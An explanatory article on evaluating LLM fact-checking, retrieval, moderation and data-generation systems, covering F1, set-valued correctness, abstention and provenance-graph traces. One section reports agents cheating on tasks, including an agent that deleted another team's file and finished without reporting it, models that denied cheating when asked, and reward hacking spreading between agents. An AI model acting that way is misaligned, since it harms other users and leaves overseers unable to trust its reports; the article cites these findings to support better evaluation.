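# Evaluating LLM systems that retrieve evidence, write rationales and generate data: why F1 and accuracy are not enough

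## What these systems produce and how F1 and accuracy score it

Evaluators test a machine-learning system by running it on cases for which people have already settled the right answer and measuring how well its output matches. For decades the typical system was a classifier, a program that reads an input such as an email or a medical record and assigns it a label. It chooses the label from a fixed set of categories with written definitions, called its label ontology. The gold label is the one the evaluator treats as correct. Accuracy and F1, two of the most widely used scores for classifiers, each measure how well the predicted labels match the gold labels, as a number between 0 and 1.

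Large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to generate text, can work as classifiers. Systems built around them often also look up sources, give reasons for their verdicts and write labelled examples for training other models. Accuracy and F1 don't directly measure any of this additional work.

### From one label to many outputs

Fact-checking is a convenient example because fact-checking systems range from simple to complex. The simplest takes a claim and returns only "true" or "false", so the label is all an evaluator can inspect.

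Adding a retriever changes this. A retriever is a component, a part of the system with its own output. Given a query, it returns a ranked list of passages from a document collection or the web. Another component then reads the claim and the passages and gives the verdict. If it also states its reasons, those are a further output, the rationale. Several such components working in sequence or in a loop, at least one of them an LLM, make up a multi-component agent. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one with three stages. The LLM splits a complex claim into sub-claims, searches the web and summarises what it finds as evidence, then writes a justification along with the verdict. The paper notes that existing evaluations concentrate on the last stage.

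A fact-checking system can return much more than that. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) studies one whose verdict writer reads at most eight passages, then returns a verdict, a stance and a confidence for each passage, the passages it cites, the share of the claim's assertions that the evidence covers, and a free-text justification. Fixed rules then compare these fields with one another and can overturn the verdict. The agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) also chooses how to gather evidence. In up to eight rounds, it picks among a web search, two searches of the scholarly literature and a tool that runs code, so the steps leading to a verdict can differ from claim to claim.

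Some systems are given the verdict instead of producing it. In 2026, CheckThat!, a series of shared tasks on automated fact-checking, added a task in which systems write complete fact-checking articles. The pipeline in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) gives its language model a professional fact-checker's verdict and has it write an article that leads to that verdict, so scoring the verdict would only score the input.

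The last component is a data generator, which produces labels or whole examples for training other models. In *FISCAL* (2025), a project on financial claims, the generator makes triplets of a claim, a document and a label, and two other LLMs check whether each triplet is correct. The developers then use the data to train a smaller model that answers only "yes" or "no". So a complicated system can produce a plain classifier, which learns from any errors the checks missed. People tend to check little of this data themselves. *InFi-Check* (2026) generated 15,660 training samples without human effort, and expert annotators examined 100 of them.

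### The classical scores on a worked example

A hypothetical system checks 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false and 800 are true. It flags 160 of the false claims and 40 of the true ones as false. It retrieves passages for every claim and writes a rationale for every verdict. It also labels new claims, which its developers use to train a smaller model.

A confusion matrix sorts the 1,000 verdicts by predicted label and gold label. False claims are the class of interest, so "positive" means "false claim", and a true positive is a false claim that the system labeled false.

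| | Gold label: false | Gold label: true |
|---|---|---|
| System's label: false | 160 true positives (TP) | 40 false positives (FP) |
| System's label: true | 40 false negatives (FN) | 760 true negatives (TN) |

Four scores follow from these counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) = 920 / 1,000 = 0.92
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 160 / 200 = 0.80
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 160 / 200 = 0.80
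- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 320 / 400 = 0.80

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the system flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either is low. Evaluators use it because a useless system can still have high accuracy. A program that called all 1,000 claims true would have an accuracy of 0.80 but an F1 of 0, because it would catch no false claims.

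The measure comes from document search. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace it to a 1979 textbook by the information scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen. They trace its name to a 1992 conference on information extraction, and the letter F seems to have come from a misreading of the book. The formula leaves out true negatives because a search engine leaves an enormous number of irrelevant documents unretrieved, and nobody wants to reward it for each one. In classification, true negatives usually matter. F1 would still be 0.80 if the invented system had left alone 76 or 76,000 true claims instead of 760.

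F1 also doesn't show which way a system errs. Christen and colleagues construct two classifiers for the same 1,000 cases, one with precision 0.942 and recall 0.650, the other with precision 0.654 and recall 0.933. The first misses about a third of the cases it should catch, and about a third of the second's flags are false alarms, yet both have an F1 of 0.769. They conclude that nobody should report F1 without precision and recall. They also point out that F1, unlike precision and recall, doesn't estimate a probability. A related measure, F* = TP / (TP + FP + FN), does. In the worked example, 240 claims are false, flagged or both, and 160 are both, so F* is 0.67. F* ranks systems in the same order as F1, so its only advantage is that it can be read as a probability.

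With more than two labels the confusion matrix gets a row and a column for each, and accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the total. Macro-F1 treats each class in turn as the positive one, computes its F1 and takes the plain average:

Macro-F1 = (F1 of class 1 + … + F1 of class n) / n

For the class "true" in the example, F1 is 2 × 760 / (2 × 760 + 40 + 40) = 0.95, so macro-F1 is (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875. Macro-F1 gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. Micro-F1 pools the counts of all classes and computes one F1 from the totals. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that micro-F1 equals accuracy when each case has exactly one label, so reporting both is redundant.

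A different formula is also called macro-F1. It averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the worked example this also gives 0.875, because the system makes as many false positives as false negatives. When one type of error outnumbers the other, the two formulas can give different scores. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the scores can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank the same classifiers differently. Published macro-F1 scores are therefore hard to compare unless each paper gives its formula.

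### What a label score takes for granted

All these scores rest on assumptions that evaluators rarely write down, but they can test each one later.

| Assumption | Step that tests it |
|---|---|
| The label set is fixed | Checking whether each case has one correct label |
| Each case has one correct label | Checking whether each case has one correct label |
| The label is the whole output | Scoring retrieved evidence and citations; scoring the rationale; scoring generated labels and training data |
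| The test labels are independent of the system | Recording what produced each output; scoring generated labels and training data |
| The test mix resembles use | Comparing results across domains |

Hu and Zhou (2024), in *Unveiling LLM Evaluation Focused on Metrics*, note that the usual formulas assume the system and the gold standard use the same set of labels. Fact-checking datasets use different sets. FEVER, whose claims derive from Wikipedia, has three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. AVeriTeC, which collects real-world claims, adds a fourth for conflicting evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues let their system use all four and, on FEVER, counted "conflicting evidence" as "not enough information". That is reasonable, but the score depends on this choice by the evaluator. Refusals to answer pose the same problem. *EviScene* (2026), which assesses the factuality of images,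 counts an answer as wrong if the model declines the image on content grounds three times in a row. The invented system has no label for claims on which it found no evidence, so it has to label them "true" or "false".

Hu and Zhou also say the formulas require a single label for each case and perfect labelling. Some claims have several defensible labels, so a mismatch with the gold label is not necessarily an error.

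A plain classifier outputs only a label, but the systems built on top of it all produce more than that. One claim in the data of Pavlíček and colleagues is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The retriever found the sentence that shows the opposite. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the evidence refutes the claim, but it then put "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage backed that verdict, a validation rule changed it to "not enough information". Accuracy records one error. It doesn't show that the retrieval was complete and the reasoning sound, or that the problem was in the verdict field and the validation rule.

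A system can also reach a correct label by guessing, or while citing a passage that has nothing to do with the claim, so the 920 correct verdicts in the worked example may come with far fewer than 920 good rationales. *EviScene* therefore reports macro-F1 and the recall of each class on 1,527 test images (377 labeled "supported" and 1,150 "refuted"), and separately checks the model's stated grounds against private reference material.

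Test labels most easily lose their independence when a system makes training data. Suppose the smaller model in the example learns to copy the larger system exactly, mistakes included. On the 1,000 claims, its F1 is 1.00 against the larger system's labels, which measures only agreement with that system, and 0.80 against the gold labels. Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, calls this circular evaluation and reports a real case involving subject classifiers for scientific records at the US Department of Energy. Micro-F1 on broad subject categories was about 0.64 against labels from the same indexing process that had supplied the training labels, and about 0.37 against labels that Vasquez had re-checked by hand. The size of the gap is only illustrative because one person re-checked the 1,000 records, nobody measured whether a second person would have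 agreed, and the scoring rules also changed between the two tests.

The remaining assumption is that the test cases represent those the system will meet in use. Hu and Zhou describe the test set as a random sample of the texts the model will work on, and a score carries over to use only to the extent that this is true. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, ask developers to use test cases that mimic what real users submit and do not appear in the model's training data, and to update them as usage changes. In the worked example, one claim in five is false. A newsroom that sends only suspicious claims to the checker would see a larger share of false claims, and F1 varies with this base rate even if the system does not change.

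Even a perfectly representative sample leaves some uncertainty, which the four scores don't show. Rudd and colleagues give the standard formula for the number of cases needed, n = z²m(1 − m) / ε², where m is the expected score, ε is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an expected score of 0.80 and a margin of 0.05, n is about 246. Recall in the example is calculated from only the 200 false claims, however large the full test set is, so its margin is about ±0.055.

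### Fixed thresholds in product work

Teams often turn a score into a target, such as releasing a product once F1 is above 0.9. To study how well this serves people who build products on LLMs, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap* between February and May 2025. The participants included engineers, designers, data scientists and researchers, in organisations that ranged from tiny start-ups to firms with more than 500 staff. The semi-structured interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes each, and the research team coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

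Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One, who works on a chatbot for municipal services, described getting a score of 4.6 out of ten and having no idea why. Another asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness, meaning how far the answers rest on the retrieved documents, and heard no plan beyond watching for trends. The interviewees attributed the difficulty to the number of interacting parts. A poor score may come from the prompt, the retrieval settings, the model, or some combination, and the team can't tell which from the score alone.

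The study's researchers give "F1 must exceed 0.9" as their own example of a threshold that a team could once set in advance and keep. They argue that with LLM products, teams renegotiate what counts as success in each project, partly because outputs vary between runs and partly because users disagree about what is correct. F1 was useful to at least one participant, a data scientist in content moderation, whose team chose it because colleagues who did not know what it meant could still follow a single number.

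This is self-reported evidence from a small group that the researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, and only one of the 19 worked mainly on classification. It is therefore weak evidence about whether thresholds work for a plain classifier, where a team that sees low recall can at least try moving the cut-off or collecting more examples of the class. It is more relevant to systems like the invented fact-checker. To raise the fact-checker's F1 from 0.80 to 0.90 while keeping the two kinds of error equal, the team would have to cut each from 40 to 20. The score doesn't show whether the 80 wrong verdicts began with a passage that the retriever missed, a passage that the model misread, or a correct conclusion put in the wrong field.

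## Checking whether each case has one correct label

The 80 verdicts counted as errors in the worked example are wrong only if each claim has one correct label and the gold label is that label. Evaluators can test this assumption on a sample before they rely on any score. It fails if the label set changed after the test cases were labelled, or if a claim has more than one defensible label. It also fails when a system declines to answer or answers in free text that has to be translated into a label.

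### Relabelling a sample

At least two people who know the subject independently label the same cases using the written definitions, without seeing the gold label or the system's verdict. For each case, they mark every label a careful person could defend, choose the one they think is best, and note which part of the definition they relied on. They can also answer that the material isn't enough to decide. If they gave only the best label, an evaluator couldn't tell a clear case from one where both people happened to choose the same label out of several defensible ones.

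Evaluators often summarise agreement on the best label with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each call 80% of claims true, we would expect them to agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). An observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

The sample has to include verdicts that match the gold label as well as verdicts that don't. Reviewers who check only mismatches can reclassify errors as acceptable but can't find matches to bad gold labels, so their review can only raise the score. For the invented system, they might review all 80 mismatches and a random 200 of the 920 matches.

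Evaluators need to sort disagreements by cause, because the remedies differ. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which an LLM labels a daily sample of what users saw. Experts examine widely viewed items that the LLM flags day after day. If the policy is ambiguous, the team clarifies it. If the item is a new kind of threat, enforcement staff handle it. If the LLM was wrong, the item goes into the gold set and is used to improve the prompt.

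### When the label set changes

To compare two versions of the labels, the evaluator sets the old and new definitions side by side, has people label the same sample under each, and counts the labels that change. Suppose the invented system's developers decide that claims that were once true but are now out of date should count as false. This moves 30 claims that the system labelled "true" from true negatives to false negatives. Accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.89 and F1 from 0.80 to 0.74, although the system has not changed.

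Pinterest's labels follow the policy in force when they are assigned. Dobi and colleagues store the policy version with each output and periodically relabel older samples under the new policy, so that a change in the measured violation rate doesn't merely reflect a change in policy.

Competing definitions can also be in use at the same time. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLMs to label descriptions of bioassays, which are laboratory tests of a substance's effect on a biological system. PubChem, a public chemistry database, has three categories for an assay's format, while the specialist ontology the researchers used has six at its top level. Labels made with that ontology in two databases, BARD and ChEMBL, differed for 24 of the 236 assays labelled in both.

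The choice of reference labels greatly affected the scores. On one set of 226 assays, the models' majority vote matched 65% of the labels that third parties had supplied to PubChem. The vote matched 86% of the BARD labels available for that set. The researchers trust BARD more because scientists involved in the original experiments reviewed its labels.

People can also misapply a definition they know. An industry expert in the same study labelled a test on the yeast *Candida albicans* "cell-based", as its title suggested, overlooking that the ontology puts single-celled organisms under "organism-based". The expert changed the label after seeing a model's evidence. Removing the definitions from the prompt also changed the three proprietary models' predictions for between 3.1% and 10.8% of assays, depending on the model. A version check therefore has to cover the definitions in the system's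 prompt as well as those the annotators use.

A mismatch between the policy used to label the data and the categories a system was trained on can make the system look worse than it is, but it may not explain all of a poor score. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under its own policy. Llama Guard 4, a safety model trained on a different set of harm categories, had an F1 of 0.14 on the 1,000 posts they had drawn at random. Its F1 rose to 0.24 when the prompt included Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was built from reached 0.44 with the same policy. Only 2.7% of these 1,000 posts were unsafe, so recall is measured on about 27 posts and all three scores are imprecise.

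### When several labels are defensible

Some cases have more than one acceptable label under a single, stable set of definitions. Correctness is then set-valued: a label is correct if it belongs to the set of labels that reviewers accept for that case. Accuracy becomes

Set-valued accuracy = (cases where the system's label is in the accepted set) / (all cases)

This equals ordinary accuracy when every accepted set contains just the gold label.

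Suppose reviewers of the invented system find that 48 of its 80 errors are defensible. Counting these as correct raises its accuracy from 920 / 1,000 = 0.920 to 968 / 1,000 = 0.968. If the reviewers also reject 6 of 200 sampled verdicts that matched the gold labels, that 3% rate implies about 28 bad verdicts among all 920 matches, and the estimate drops to 0.940. F1 is harder to adjust because a claim that is defensibly both true and false belongs to neither the positive nor the negative class. All later calculations use the original gold labels and 920 correct verdicts.

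The expert in the bioassay study reviewed 11 assays for which the models had disagreed with a database about the detection method, the physical technique that produces the reading. For six assays, the expert judged that the method could not be defined from the description, and for another three, the expert accepted more than one method. The other two were disagreements about a single correct label. Van Weesep and colleagues chose these assays because they were contested, and used only one expert, so the proportions are weak evidence about bioassays in general.

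### The Reddit study

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) applied set-valued correctness to more than 193,000 content-moderation decisions on Reddit, where they both work. A model proposed removing or approving each item. The study used past data, and the proposals did not affect users. A conventional evaluation would compare each proposal with the human moderators' decision.

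O'Herlihy and Català also gave each proposal to a second LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to audit. This auditor received the content, Reddit's platform-wide rules, the community's own rules, past precedents and the proposed decision. It wrote out its reasoning, cited a rule and rated the weight of precedent. It next answered whether the opposite decision would be justifiable too, and finally assigned one of three levels:

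- **Robustly defensible:** a written rule clearly authorises the decision.
- **Plausibly defensible:** the rules are ambiguous about the case but could reasonably support the decision.
- **Indefensible:** no written rule authorises the decision, the content in fact complies with the cited rule, or the reasoning relies on ideas that aren't in the rules.

Two indexes summarise the audits:

Defensibility Index = (robustly defensible + plausibly defensible decisions) / (all audited decisions)

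Ambiguity Index = (decisions whose opposite is also justifiable) / (all audited decisions)

The researchers suggest automating moderation only where the Defensibility Index is at least 0.90 and the Ambiguity Index is at most 0.15. They report results for a random sample, which represents normal traffic, and a balanced sample with extra contested cases.

| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
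| Audited decisions | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| F1 against moderators' decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| False negatives judged defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

A false negative here is an item that the moderators removed and the model approved. The auditor found about four in five of these approvals defensible under the written rules. It also found that in about 6% of cases the model and the moderators agreed on a decision the rules did not support. O'Herlihy and Català conclude that agreement with past labels is the wrong target in a system governed by rules, because it penalises valid decisions.

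The paper's main result is the gap between F1 and the Defensibility Index, which is 46.6 percentage points on the random sample and 33 on the balanced one. The two metrics measure different things, because F1 ignores true negatives (here, items that both the model and the moderators left up), while the index counts every decision. The invented fact-checker's accuracy is 12 points higher than its F1 even before considering which labels are defensible.

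The balanced sample allows a fairer comparison, because the researchers report that the model and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 of the sample's 19,899 decisions. They agreed on the other 66.0%, so the gap is 21 points instead of the headline 33. Counting the 5,449 disagreements that the auditor judged defensible adds 27 points to the agreement rate, and excluding decisions that matched the moderators' but had no support in the rules subtracts about 6. The gap is still large, provided the auditor is right.

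The auditor may be too lenient. It sees the proposed decision and checks only whether the rules could support it, which is a lower bar than deciding the case afresh. Approvals are especially easy to defend because they need only the absence of a violation, and every false negative is an approval. The auditor is also inconsistent on hard cases. When the researchers had it rate 100 contested cases 1,000 times each, it rated 44 of them defensible in at least 10% of runs and indefensible in at least 10%. In one analysis of the balanced sample, the same model served as both moderator and auditor, which the researchers warn can inflate the auditor's confidence in the moderator's decisions.

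O'Herlihy and Català offer four checks to answer the objection that the indexes only record the auditor's preferences. One is the high share of defensible false negatives. They argue that an auditor biased towards the moderating model would give it a low Defensibility Index, but such a bias would produce a high one, so this check fails. Another is that the auditor's internal confidence varies most between runs for the cases it calls ambiguous. The ambiguity labels and the confidence measurements come from the same auditor, so this check can't rule out a bias that affects both.

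The human check is better evidence, although it is small. In it, 121 people rated 30 cases, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's, where 1 would mean the same order. People and the auditor therefore tend to order cases similarly, but they may draw the line between defensible and indefensible in different places, and the 80% figure depends on that line.

In the remaining check, the researchers varied how specific the rules were. They took 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large community whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade, and audited each against three versions of the rules.

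| Rules shown to the auditor | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 97.4% | 18.2% | 962 |
| Headings with short descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% | 757 |
| Full text with examples and exceptions | 98.1% | 7.4% | 722 |

The content, decisions and auditor stayed the same, so the 10.8-point fall in ambiguity comes from the wording. Most of the fall came from adding short descriptions. The Ambiguity Index fell most for removals, from 32.0% to 10.2%, because a removal needs a rule that authorises it and a heading often doesn't make clear whether the rule does.

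This is good evidence that the Ambiguity Index responds to the text of the rules, but weaker support for the Defensibility Index, which hardly moved. O'Herlihy and Català take this to mean that the decisions were defensible all along, but an auditor that tends to accept any decision would also produce a steady, high figure. A separate test is evidence against the extreme case, an auditor that accepts everything. The researchers reversed 123 decisions, and the auditor's confidence signals, combined with a check that the cited rule exists, caught 115 of them.

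The researchers' employer also has an interest in the result, since automating decisions is easier to justify if the model's apparent errors are mostly valid. A more convincing test would have people outside Reddit judge a sample of the disagreements without knowing which decision came from the model. Until someone does this, the 80% figure is only one LLM's estimate, though many of the disagreements are plausibly defensible.

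The two indexes together still help evaluators decide what to fix. Among 270 communities with at least 25 audited decisions, 65 had high averages on both the Defensibility Index (92.2%) and the Ambiguity Index (23.0%), which suggests vague community rules rather than a faulty model. Another 40 averaged only 67.7% on the Defensibility Index. An evaluator could not separate these two groups with F1 alone.

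People also find such cases hard to settle. When Majumdar and colleagues built their Bluesky dataset, two of them labelled every post independently and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.813. Later, two of the researchers reviewed posts that two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, had labelled differently. For each post, they recorded which model had made the better decision, with "both" and "neither" as options. They agreed much less often, with a kappa of 0.27 on the better decision and 0.25 on which model had cited better support from the policy. On one crude post about Christianity, Gemma 4 chose "intolerance" and Qwen 3.5 chose "rude". One researcher accepted both decisions and the other preferred Gemma 4's.

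The second exercise covered only posts on which two models had already disagreed, so a lower kappa was likely, and none of the annotators was a professional moderator. Low agreement also doesn't prove that both labels are defensible, since one reviewer may be wrong. Still, the result shows that a dataset with a high overall kappa can contain a group of contested cases, where many of a good system's apparent errors will fall.

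### When free text has to become a label

Evaluators can't calculate a score for labels until every output is a label. If the invented system wrote "misleading, because the figure dates from 2009", someone would have to decide whether that means "false". Developers can avoid this problem by restricting the model to a fixed list of labels, as van Weesep and colleagues did with the models they ran themselves. This makes scoring easy but forces a single answer, which they found unsuitable for some assays. They also left invalid answers out of their per-class scores, which can inflate a model's scores if it tends to give invalid answers on difficult cases.

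Question-answering benchmarks often skip the mapping and compare words. Their score is also called F1 and uses the same formula, but it counts words instead of cases. Precision is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the system's answer. Suppose the question is when people first landed on the Moon and the reference answer is "July 1969". A system answers "The first Moon landing took place in July 1969". Scoring programs usually drop articles, which leaves eight words, two of them in the reference. Precision is 2/8, recall is 2/2, and F1 is 0.40. The wrong answer "July 1968" gets a higher F1, 0.50, because its precision and recall are both 1/2.

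Because of this penalty on correct but differently worded answers, Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *FAIR-RAG*, added a second measure in which an LLM judged whether each answer from their retrieval system meant the same as a reference answer. On 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the system's best word-overlap F1 was 0.731, while the LLM judged up to 84.7% of its answers correct.

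Wording may not explain all of that difference. F1 gives partial credit, whereas the LLM judges each answer either right or wrong. The LLM also makes mistakes. A human expert who checked 300 answers without seeing its decisions agreed with it on 90% of them. Evaluators who use an LLM to map text to labels therefore need to measure its errors before treating the result as a label score.

### When the system declines to answer

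Suppose the developers of the invented system let it answer "cannot decide", and it does so for 100 claims, 60 that it previously got right and 40 that it got wrong. It now has 860 correct verdicts and 40 wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 0.920 to 0.860 if abstentions count as errors, as repeated refusals do in EviScene, but rises to 860 / 900 = 0.956 if the evaluator excludes them.

Neither figure is enough to decide whether the change was an improvement. The evaluator also needs the coverage (the share of claims that the system answers), which is now 0.90. The system now gives 60 fewer correct verdicts and 40 fewer wrong ones. If an abstention does no harm or good in itself, the change is an improvement only when a wrong verdict does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

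*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Accuracy doesn't show how often either model guessed when it didn't know, so the test's overall score penalises wrong guesses. This can change the order. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but GPT-6 Astra had a higher overall score, 44 against 43.

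The test also has a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it fails to answer a question correctly. In the same earlier ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that knows little can achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

The gold labels need a "cannot decide" option too. In the bioassay study, the expert called six assays impossible to define. The models reported low confidence on these assays but still gave a label. A model that declined would have been right, but an evaluator would have marked it wrong if the gold set had a definite label for every case.

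## Recording what produced each output

Relabelling shows which verdicts were right. An evaluator also needs the trace, the stored log of a run, to judge how well the retriever, the verdict writer or the rationale did on a claim. Developers have to start collecting traces before the test, because much of the material can't be recovered afterwards. Web pages change, providers replace models, and a second run of the same system may retrieve different passages.

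### What to store

For the invented fact-checker, the trace of each of the 1,000 claims needs at least these items:

| Item | Details to keep | What an evaluator can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Exact text, search tool, settings | Whether the system searched for the right thing |
| Retrieved passages | Full text, source, version, publication date, date of retrieval, rank | What evidence the model had in front of it |
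| Prompts | Full text, including the label definitions | Whether the instructions matched the current policy |
| Models | Exact version and settings of each one | Whether two runs are comparable |
| Tool calls | Arguments, outputs, errors, permissions | What the system did besides writing text |
| Intermediate claims | Text and the step that wrote it | Where the reasoning first went wrong |
| Final outputs | Verdict, rationale and citations, before and after any automatic correction | Whether a later rule changed a correct answer |

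The record needs the text of each passage, not just a link, because the page can change. If a website corrects a figure in April, a reviewer who follows the link in May may reject a citation that was accurate in March. The record also needs earlier versions of the verdict. In the Labor Day case, a validation rule replaced the model's verdict, so the final label alone would not have shown what the model wrote.

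### What an outcome score can hide

The tool calls matter most when a system acts as well as writes, because an agent can pass a test by cheating. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate is 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

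In one example, an agent had to free space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A test that measured only free space would pass this run. To see the problem, an evaluator would need the deletion command and information about who was using the file.

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar rates is uncertain. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to come from this uncertainty. The rates come from 25 scenarios that Gray Swan chose, so they don't predict how often a fact-checker built on one of these models would cheat.

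Other evaluators also look for cheating in the full record. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has an LLM read each model's whole sequence of reasoning and actions. NIST, the US standards institute, searched transcripts it had collected for other purposes, and people confirmed each successful cheat that NIST reported. Evaluators can therefore use stored transcripts to answer questions that nobody had in mind during the test. Both institutes warn that their tools may miss some cheating.

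Asking an agent how it produced an output is no substitute for recording it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated in an AISI test on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

When several agents work together, the trace should also include what each one read from the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. A log of only the final submissions would show the cheats but not how they spread between teammates.

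### From a log to a provenance graph

A log lists events in order, but one event can follow another without depending on it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, define a provenance graph that records how the parts of a run are connected. An evaluator can build one from a trace in five steps:

1. Make a node for every artifact, meaning anything with content to compare, such as a claim, query, passage, tool output or verdict.
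2. Make a node for every action, such as a search or a call to a model, with its start time, end time and whoever or whatever performed it.
3. Split log entries that combine the two. An entry for a search and its three results becomes one action and three artifacts.
4. Connect the nodes with edges, each labelled with the type of relation.
5. Mark the origin of each edge. Either the software logged it, a person or model inferred it later, or the system itself declared it, as it does when it cites a source.

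The graph is G = (V, E, τ, λ, α), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of edges. The function τ gives each node its type, λ gives each edge its relation, and α holds further details such as times and origins. Two nodes can have several edges between them.

Wang and colleagues use nine relations:

| Relation | It holds when | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The software supplied an artifact to an action | Log |
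| Generate | An action produced an artifact | Log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Log if the store keeps versions, otherwise inference |
| Derive | One artifact's content is a transformation of another's, such as a summary | Comparison of the contents, or the system's own statement |
| Trigger | An action happened because of an artifact or an earlier action | Log for automatic reactions, otherwise inference, for example by rerunning |
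| Depend-on | An action would have gone differently without an artifact or an earlier action | Inference, for example by rerunning without it |
| Support | An artifact's content, if true, is good enough reason to accept a claim or take an action | Judgement, or the system's own statement |
| Contradict | Two artifacts' contents cannot both be true | Judgement, or the system's own statement |
| Invalidate | Later and at least equally authoritative information makes a claim, stored note or action unusable | Judgement, or the system's own statement |

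### One claim as a graph

Suppose the fact-checker receives the claim "Arden has no public library", about an invented town. One action uses the claim and generates a search query. The retriever uses the query and generates three passages:

- a page from the town's website, retrieved in March 2026, which gives the current opening hours of Arden's public library;
- a newspaper report from 2019, which says that the library is closed for repairs;
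- an article about a new public library in Ardenville, a different town.

The verdict call uses the claim and all three passages and correctly generates the verdict "false". A separate call then uses the passages and the verdict to generate a rationale, which states that Arden has a public library and cites the town's page.

The graph records the citation as a Support edge from the town's page to the rationale, marked as declared by the system. A reviewer reads both texts, agrees that the page supports the rationale, and adds a second Support edge, marked as inferred. Keeping the two edges separate lets an evaluator measure citation support by comparing what the system cites with what supports its statements. The town's page and the newspaper report would seem to conflict without their stored dates, but the library could have been closed in 2019 and open in 2026, so the reviewer adds no Contradict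 edge between them.

### Influence and support

The graph shows that the verdict call had three passages, but not which of them affected the verdict. To find out, the developers leave out one passage at a time and rerun the call several times, because outputs vary between runs. The verdict stays "false" without the town's page but changes to "true" without the Ardenville article. The model evidently mistook the library in Ardenville for one in Arden.

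The town's page supports the verdict but didn't influence it. The graph gets a Depend-on edge from the verdict call to the Ardenville article because that article influenced the verdict, even though it doesn't support the verdict. This claim counts as a success when measuring accuracy, and it would also pass a citation check. The same mistake could produce a wrong verdict on the next claim about a town with a similar name.

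An agent's memory can also influence its actions without supporting them. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that acts on an incorrect stored note. The note triggered the action whether or not it was true, so the graph should include a Trigger edge. It should include a Support edge only if the note's content would have justified the action.

Someone who knows nothing about the run can judge support by comparing the two texts. The evaluator has to decide in advance how strong the support must be, or reviewers will apply different standards. To establish influence, evaluators have to find out what the system would have produced otherwise, which takes reruns or software that tracks how information moves through the system. The model's account of its reasoning is only another declared statement and doesn't establish influence, because a model may cite a passage it did not use.

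More detailed logging, even of every token, would cost more and still not show what supported or influenced a result. Wang and colleagues therefore advise teams that need an auditable agent to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun steps and on rules for human annotation.

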